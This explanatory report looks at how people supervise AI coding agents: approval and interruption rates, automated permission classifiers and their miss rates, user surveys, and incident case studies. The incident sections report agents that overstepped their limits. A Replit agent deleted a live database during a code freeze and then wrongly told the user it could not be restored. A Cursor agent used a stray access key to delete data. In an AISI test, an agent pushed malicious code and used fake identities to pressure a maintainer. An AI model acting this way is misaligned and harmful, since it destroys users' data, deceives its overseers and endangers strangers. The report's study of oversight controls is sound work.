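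### A million actions

The largest published record is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In February, Anthropic analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message.

Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so they had Anthropic's own model, Claude, score each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant nothing would happen if the action went wrong, and a 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant it was working independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores.

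| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys inside ordinary software features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Fixing bugs in live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

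Few groups scored high on both scales, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest, such as the key-stealing code, were security tests. The small overlap doesn't prove that people withhold autonomy from risky tasks, because risky actions were rare overall. If 5% of groups were risky and 20% were highly autonomous, chance would put only 1% in both. The autonomy score also doesn't measure permission, so an agent that works out its own approach can score high even if someone must approve every step.

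About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, which leaves roughly 270,000 with no apparent human involvement. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that Claude sometimes identified a person who wasn't there, but was nearly always right when it found no human involvement. However, customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it. The share of irreversible actions is low partly because nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

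People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks are probably worth more, so if people supervised tasks according to their value, they should be involved more often in the complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which is the necessity explanation. It also suspects that more of the complex tasks come from experienced users, who tend to grant agents more independence.

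### Less approving, more interrupting

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, and new users interrupted about 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users.

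Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who still use a product after 750 sessions probably also trusted it more than those who gave up. Most interruptions seem to have had little to do with danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

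A better track record can also reduce supervision. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, as the basic rule predicts.

Independent logs suggest that people do much of their checking after the agent has finished. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but objected to its work in another 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. These programmers were early adopters working in public, so they may be more demanding than most.

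They also delegated more as the year went on. The share of sessions in which agents wrote virtually all of the code that users kept rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. In such sessions, users kept 65% of the lines the agent wrote, compared with 56% when they and the agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could mean either better code or less scrutiny. Code from these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves, which makes better code less likely to be the whole explanation.

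How much freedom people give an agent also depends on how well they know the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, and each instruction from an expert to about twelve. The gap appeared in every band of task value, which Anthropic estimated from what freelancers would charge for similar work, so differences in task value don't fully explain it. But the comparison is between different people, so it can't show whether the same person gives Claude less freedom when a task is worth more.

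### From human approval to automated review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. If 99 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 99 of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work, which is better evidence of how they used their control. They were willing to refuse an agent, but mostly over what it planned to do rather than over individual commands.

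By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines. If users followed that advice, they replaced supervision with a hard limit on what the agent could reach, but if they ran the sessions on ordinary computers, they gave up supervision without replacing it.

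Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode in March as a safer alternative to skipping permission checks. It sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run immediately, as do specific commands the user has already allowed. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because users can review them later with version control. Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that approves or blocks each action.

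The classifier begins with a quick yes-or-no filter that errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of "overeager" actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. An agent is overeager if it is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, for example by deleting shared branches of code after a vague request to clean up old ones.

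The test included only 52 real overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier missed a much larger share of unauthorized actions in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks deliberately made ambiguous in this way.

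The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

OpenAI and the coding-tool company Cursor have introduced similar reviewers. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one in its Codex agent, and Cursor's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes the one Cursor introduced.

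| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, searching, edits in the project folder, specific allowed commands | Actions inside the sandbox | Many commands that are in a sandbox or on a list of allowed ones |
| What the reviewer considers | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The user's intent, the environment, security policy and the likely impact | The action, the user's request and any project files it opens |
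| How often it blocks | 0.4% of harmless actions | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Overeager actions missed in tests | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of synthetic ones | Not reported |

These percentages don't show which reviewer is best, because each company used different actions and counted them differently. Cursor tested its classifier on 6,122 labeled examples from its own developers' sessions, along with invented dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate. They report that only about 7% of chats using the reviewer had to stop for the user at least once.

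OpenAI's figures show that the sandbox, a hard limit on what Codex can do, spared people far more approvals than the automated reviewer did. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer handled the other 720, approving 713 and blocking seven. Codex found another way to continue in four of the blocked cases, leaving three for a person to decide.

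OpenAI calls its system "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent's permissions stay the same, but it has more autonomy because it no longer has to wait for a person.

All three reviewers judge an action by what it could do and whether the user wanted it. Cursor told its classifier to match its caution to the security stakes. None of the companies lists the agent's price as a factor for the reviewer to consider.

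### Are people better than the automated reviewer?

Anthropic acknowledged that someone who carefully approves every action might lose protection by switching to auto mode. It then tested how careful people are. In an experiment reported in August, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment without knowing which behavior the researchers were measuring. Partway through, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

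Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

However, the testers weren't protecting their own work. They might have refused more often if the command had threatened a project they cared about, as participants in several of the experiments described earlier did when mistakes had worse consequences for them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and a classifier may handle those better than cases that depend on what the user meant.

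Real sessions offer some support for auto mode but are harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged one mode more readily than the other, the rates for all sessions could be quite different.

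Anthropic has a commercial interest in getting people to leave its agent running. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that people tire of approving requests but noted that auto mode let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He asked for more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and it has since made it the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or code editor on every plan. The effect on safety depends on what users did before. Those who carefully approved each command now supervise less, while those who skipped the checks or allowed whole categories of commands now have an automated reviewer where they had none, since auto mode suspends the broadest of those permissions. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes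 changes to production systems.

### What users say

Surveys can add the reasons missing from logs. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then surveyed 115 to see how common the interviewees' habits were. The percentages below come from the 107 who answered the questions about permissions.

| What respondents said | Share |
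|---|---|
| More likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Watch more closely when the work is important or risky | 70.1% |
| Sometimes skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information | 42.1% |
| Have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
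| Watch less after the agent has proved reliable | 31.8% |
| More careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |

The answers about isolation are the most useful for separating the effect of an agent's price from the effect of the harm it could do. An agent costs the same inside a sandbox as outside it, but it can do much less damage inside. If most people grant it more autonomy there, they are responding to the potential damage, not the price. The difference between work and personal projects, which fewer than a third reported, is harder to interpret because an employer's code may be more valuable and an employee may also have to answer for breaking it.

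Time pressure can override all of this. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something and decided to test the agent's work afterwards without reading any of it. Another said there were too many permission requests to go through. This person had worried about them at first but stopped caring once they became familiar. Work done in a hurry is often important, so urgency can reduce supervision in the cases where people say they would supervise more.

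People also probably overstate how careful they are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, whereas only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. The two groups were different, but the gap is large enough that the survey is better evidence of what people think they should watch than of how well they watch it.

A larger survey casts more doubt on the idea that people match their supervision to the stakes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how much autonomy they gave in 11 kinds of work. Differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% could reflect how each person varies autonomy between kinds of work, or it could be noise.

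The 2.1% figure doesn't rule out that people respond to consequences, because categories such as "testing" include both trivial and dangerous jobs. People did distinguish somewhat between actions. Only 21% often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside services. But 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who reviewed code carefully.

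The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving more actions without close review than other respondents did, for six of the seven types of action. Among people who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Some of these developers may rely on later tests and reviews to catch mistakes, which would be reasonable for faulty code but wouldn't help if an agent had already sent a password to a stranger.

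There is some evidence that accountability affects how much autonomy people grant. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers, in which Choudhuri and colleagues found that people would accept less autonomy when they were responsible for the outcome. That survey asked what people would accept, not what they did. In the newer survey, 46% worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs, yet half admitted sometimes approving code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Fear of blame may make people uneasy about an agent's work, but they may still lack the time to check it.

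The surveys and logs suggest that supervision depends on perceived consequences, but also on habit, personal style and lack of time, perhaps just as strongly. None of these studies measured the price of the agent, so it could still matter.

### Cheaper models and subagents

Nobody appears to have published data on whether people check cheap models less closely than expensive ones. The companies that sell agents have the necessary logs, but a simple comparison would be misleading. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 73% of respondents chose models according to task difficulty, so cheap models probably get easier work that needs less checking. They may also make more mistakes, which would be a reason to check them more. A cleaner test would be for a provider to cut a model's price without changing the model. If users then approved its actions more freely on the same kinds of task, price would be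 a likely reason.

Comparing products can't settle the question either, because they differ in who uses them and how, as well as in what they cost. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 agent-written code changes that projects had accepted in May and June 2026. A person had reviewed 88% of the changes by Cursor and 33% of those by Claude Code.

Anthropic's rules for auto mode depend on a model's generation rather than its price, presumably because newer models are more reliable or work better with the classifier. According to its documentation, Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, can't use auto mode, and neither can Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model from the same generation. Sessions with either model start with manual approval. The newer Haiku 5.5 can use auto mode.

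Subagents are closer to cheap, disposable workers. A main agent starts them to handle parts of a task, sometimes on a cheaper model, and discards them when they finish. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 48% of Claude Code sessions used at least one subagent.

Auto mode checks subagents at least as thoroughly as the main agent. The classifier reviews the assignment before a subagent starts, applies the usual rules to each of its actions, and reviews its work and final report at the end. The check on the assignment matters because a subagent takes its instructions from the main agent, not the user. Without that check, the classifier could mistake a task the user never requested for one the user had authorized. The final check is weaker because a suspicious report still reaches the main agent, with a warning attached.

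People probably watch subagents much less closely. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said you can't really perceive what subagents are doing or what instructions they are using. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. These difficulties come from the number of agents running at once and how little of their work appears on the screen, so using the most expensive model for every subagent would not remove them.

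## Incidents: cheap systems that did expensive damage

In the best-documented software incidents, the operator could have replaced the faulty system for almost nothing, but the damage ran as high as $460 million. Operators then tightened their controls even though replacing the systems cost no more than before, so they were probably responding to the harm or to the blame for it.

The poor supervision before the incidents is weaker evidence of how operators usually supervise cheap systems. Poor supervision makes incidents more likely, so a collection of incidents will include many poorly supervised systems even if operators supervise most cheap systems well.

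The table compares five cases. PocketOS is a small software company, and AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models.

| Case | Cost of losing the system | Damage | Who paid | Supervision before | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Almost nothing; staff could restart the program | $460 million in losses; distorted share prices | Knight, and some other traders | Checks on incoming orders; staff watching positions | Penalty; outside review of controls |
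| Replit, July 2025 | One agent run | A live database, later recovered | The customer, in lost time; Replit gave a refund | Written instructions to the agent | Separate live and development databases |
| Amazon, December 2025 | One agent run | Interruption of one service in one region | No published cost | Permission requests by default; an engineer with broad access | Peer review for access to live systems |
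| PocketOS, April 2026 | One agent run | A live database and its backups, later recovered | PocketOS and its customers, in lost business | A separate test environment, but with a powerful access key within reach | A 48-hour delay before deletions become final |
| AISI, July 2026 | One agent run | No known lasting harm; attempted attacks on strangers | The people targeted, in time and trouble | General network monitoring | Tighter internet controls; live monitoring |

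### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to a function called Power Peg in the program that sent Knight's orders to the market. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The function relied on a counter to stop sending smaller "child" orders once they had filled the "parent" order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

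In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure at Knight required a check.

On August 1, starting at about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

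Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened. But their monitoring tool produced no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The positions were also in an account that mixed trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they came from. The technology team looked for the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempt to fix it during the 45 minutes, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on Power Peg there too and added to the damage.

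The SEC identified several missing controls:

- Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it.
- The account that held the positions had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders.
- Knight had no automatic limit on the whole firm's exposure.
- Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have triggered almost immediately. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it evidently knew how to build one.

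Having a second technician check the installation would have been an even cheaper safeguard. At $50 for an hour's work, the check would have paid for itself if it prevented one $460 million loss in nine million installations.

Knight bore most of the measurable loss itself, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. The SEC's order doesn't estimate other traders' total losses.

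Under the basic rule, a firm that bears nearly all of the harm has every reason to prevent it. Knight had that incentive and still left out cheap controls. Its reviews before the incident had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order program itself failed. The rule is therefore a poor guide to what firms do about a danger they haven't noticed.

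Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. After it lost about 60 times as much in 2012, the SEC required it to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, order programs, capital limits and emergency procedures. The software was cheap in both cases, so its price can't explain why the second response was broader. Because the SEC required the review, accountability may explain the difference better than the size of the loss.

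Knight also paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

### Coding agents and live data

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools. He had declared a "code freeze", meaning that the agent should change nothing, and had told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent deleted the app's live database anyway. Lemkin's instructions called for close supervision, but no hard limit enforced them, and the agent still had the access to delete the data.

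The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025). A user who relied on the agent's assessment might not have tried to recover the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible" and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its recovery system and worked on a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes limit the damage an agent can do or make it easier to undo, without relying on users to watch the agent more closely.

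The Amazon case is harder to assess because the company disputes the main report. In February 2026 the Financial Times linked a 13-hour interruption the previous December to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Its information came from four unnamed people, and Amazon's internal report has never been public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon publicly blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected only a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it.

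Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, PYMNTS reports in *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. But the company told the Financial Times, in a statement The Decoder quotes, that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells AI agents, which gives it a reason to play down their role.

Both accounts say that someone with too much access was using an AI tool when a live service failed, and that Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If Amazon is right that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same failure, it makes sense to restrict access to the live system regardless of what is using it, with the same review for a cheap script as for an expensive AI agent.

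In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and the backups stored with it at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found an access key on the computer and used it to make the deletion. *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and stopped some customers from doing business. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts of the incident.

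Railway eventually recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog that customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. But when a program sent the same command directly to Railway's servers, the deletion took effect immediately, so the delay didn't protect customers from mistakes by their software. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both kinds of deletion. It also said it would reconsider how much each access key should allow, according to Tom's Hardware.

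The delay gives people time to notice that an agent has deleted the wrong database, though it doesn't make the mistake less likely. If storage costs 15 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a deleted 100-gigabyte database for two more days costs about $1. Paying someone to watch the agent for even one hour would have cost far more, and that person would have had only nine seconds to intervene.

In these three cases, the operators could restore what they had lost, but other owners may not be able to. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes the loss of months of work on a finished season. In another case, a coding agent erased 48,000 files because it mishandled links between folders, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

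### A test that reached strangers

In July 2026, while AISI was testing AI agents, some of them acted against people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI was measuring how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

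In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, but accepting the code could have put the software's users at risk. The agent also sent harmful files to other people. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

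The maintainer and the other people targeted were in effect supervising AISI's agents, unpaid and without having agreed to it. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on July 28, three days after the behavior began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but no one had been monitoring the test as it ran.

The price of the agents doesn't explain this gap. AISI said it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, and there is no obvious reason to think those runs were more expensive. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable. The newer models could do more harm during a run, even though a run was still easy to end and restart.

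AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, and other affected parties about the incident, and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed its test design, and it was able to resume most of the paused tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

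Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It later published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), at the same time as AISI's follow-up. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation for that follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An operator therefore can't safely skip other controls just because a model correctly says what would be harmful.

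Outside experts disagreed about the main lesson. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute stresses the human decisions behind the incident: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Her view puts more responsibility on the people who give agents access. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organization Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep taking unauthorized routes even though the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent it. This suggests that better training may not solve the problem soon. Both views support limiting what an agent can access.

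The Record reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently announced similar incidents, which raised questions about liability. If a test run harms a stranger, it isn't obvious whether the tester or the model's developer should pay. Until that is settled, each may expect to pay for only a small share of the harm.

### Why incidents can't give rates

The controls that followed these incidents seem to reflect what could have happened as much as what did. Replit's customer and PocketOS got their data back, Amazon described its interruption as minor, and AISI found no real-world harm, yet all four operators added safeguards. Publicity may have contributed, since a company recently in the news has more to explain if the same thing happens again.

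Inexpensive mistakes by cheap systems rarely attract attention, so expensive damage looks more typical than it is. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it has a reason to emphasize the danger. Even if every case is accurate, the total doesn't include the agents that ran without trouble.

Some databases also repeat or add errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated database entry, describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin recovered the data. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) states as fact that at least two outages occurred, although Amazon says the second never affected its cloud business.

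Even a careful count can produce very different incident rates depending on which records it includes. After other testing incidents in 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth and widened the search to about 481 million records, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That lowers the rate to about one in 120 million, but many of the added records were of agents doing other kinds of work. In AISI's test, which gave agents a difficult hacking task and open internet access, they took unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12.

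None of these figures is a good estimate of how often an ordinary office agent will cause damage. To find out whether cheap agents are more dangerous because people supervise them less, researchers would need to know how many runs of cheap and expensive models had access to similar live systems, how closely people supervised them and how often they caused damage. No operator appears to have published such a comparison.

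## What the prices of agents and of review imply

An agent run now costs so little that almost any human check costs more. The value of a check depends on the damage it could prevent, so a manager who compares only the two prices may mistake checking for a waste of money.

### What a run and a review cost

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that is usually shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally available model, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's cheapest current model, costs $0.10 and $0.50, so Fable costs 80 times as much per token.

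In Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session, an agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The session costs $0.58 on Opus 5.5, including $0.08 for running it on Anthropic's computers. The same session would cost $1.08 on Fable and about $0.09 on Haiku.

People cost much more. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put software developers' median pay at about $133,000 a year in May 2024, or $64 an hour. With benefits and overhead, an experienced reviewer might cost an employer $100 an hour, so five minutes of review costs about $8.

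Automated review can cost much less than a run or much more. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation right after responding. This costs little because the computer still has the conversation in memory, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a more expensive service, in which several agents examine a proposed change to a program. A review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

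The table applies these prices to the one-hour session, assuming one short check at the end with an instruction and an answer of 100 tokens each.

| | Fable 5.2 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The run | $1.08 | $0.09 |
| One short automated check | $0.02 (2% of the run) | $0.0007 (1%) |
| Five minutes of expert review | $8 (8 times the run) | $8 (90 times) |
| Full automated code review | $20 (19 times) | $20 (over 200 times) |

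Some real sessions use far more tokens. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program over nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000. That is about $10 a session, the cost of slightly more than five minutes of review. In ordinary use, according to Anthropic, companies pay an average of about $13 per developer for each day of work with Claude Code, which is the cost of eight minutes of the developer's time.

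### Three tasks

Under the basic rule, a review is worth the chance of a failure, times the share of failures the reviewer catches, times the loss from a failure. The nine cents the run cost is too small a loss to justify reviewing it.

Suppose an agent fails once in a thousand runs. The share of failures that a reviewer catches is harder to estimate. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats. But about a third of the commands were threats, and players knew it was a test, so people at work would probably catch fewer. Anthropic's paid testers refused about 14% of dangerous commands. The table uses both catch rates, with invented losses.

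| Task | Loss if it goes wrong | Worth of review that catches two thirds | Worth of review that catches 14% | Is $8 of review worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a harmless draft | $5 of rewriting | $0.003 | $0.0007 | No |
| Change a test system | $500 of repairs | $0.33 | $0.07 | No |
| Change live customer data | $200,000 | $133 | $28 | Yes |

The review costs 90 times as much as a Haiku run in all three rows, but it is worthwhile only in the last. In that row, even an hour of review at $100 would pay for itself if it caught two thirds of failures. Switching from Haiku to Fable adds 99 cents to what the operator could lose, which raises the value of the review by less than a tenth of a cent.

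The choice of model matters much more if it changes the failure rate. If Haiku failed five times as often as Fable on the customer data, reviewing its work would be worth up to $667 instead of $133, so the cheaper agent would warrant more supervision.

For the test system, review would be worthwhile if the agent failed more than about once in 40 runs, and some agents may be that unreliable. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* reports that on ShellBench, a test of AI agents on simulated workplace tasks, about 10% of the runs that completed the task correctly (2,589 of 26,151) had safety failures. Many such failures might cost nothing, and a safety benchmark may contain more traps than ordinary work. But a reviewer who checked only whether the results were correct would have missed all of these failures.

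### Why cheap agents may get less supervision

Low prices let one person start more agents than anyone could watch. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one researcher and dozens of agents spent 11 days writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents produced 13 million lines of code. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need about 150 days to read them all.

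Anthropic then had 1,000 agents reproduce the proof with no researcher steering them. One agent led and assigned work to the other 999. The run lasted 28.7 hours, so one person watching all of it without a break could have given each agent about 1.7 minutes of attention.

Time was a bigger obstacle to more human supervision than money. The agents wrote roughly 2 billion tokens, which would cost about $80,000 at Fable 5.2's list price, or $80 per agent. Five minutes of human review per agent would have added about a tenth to that cost, but it would have taken 83 hours, nearly three times as long as the run.

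The same shortage of attention appears in everyday programming. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per Anthropic engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Customers told the company that developers skimmed many changes. If reviewing time stays the same while output triples, each change gets a third as much attention.

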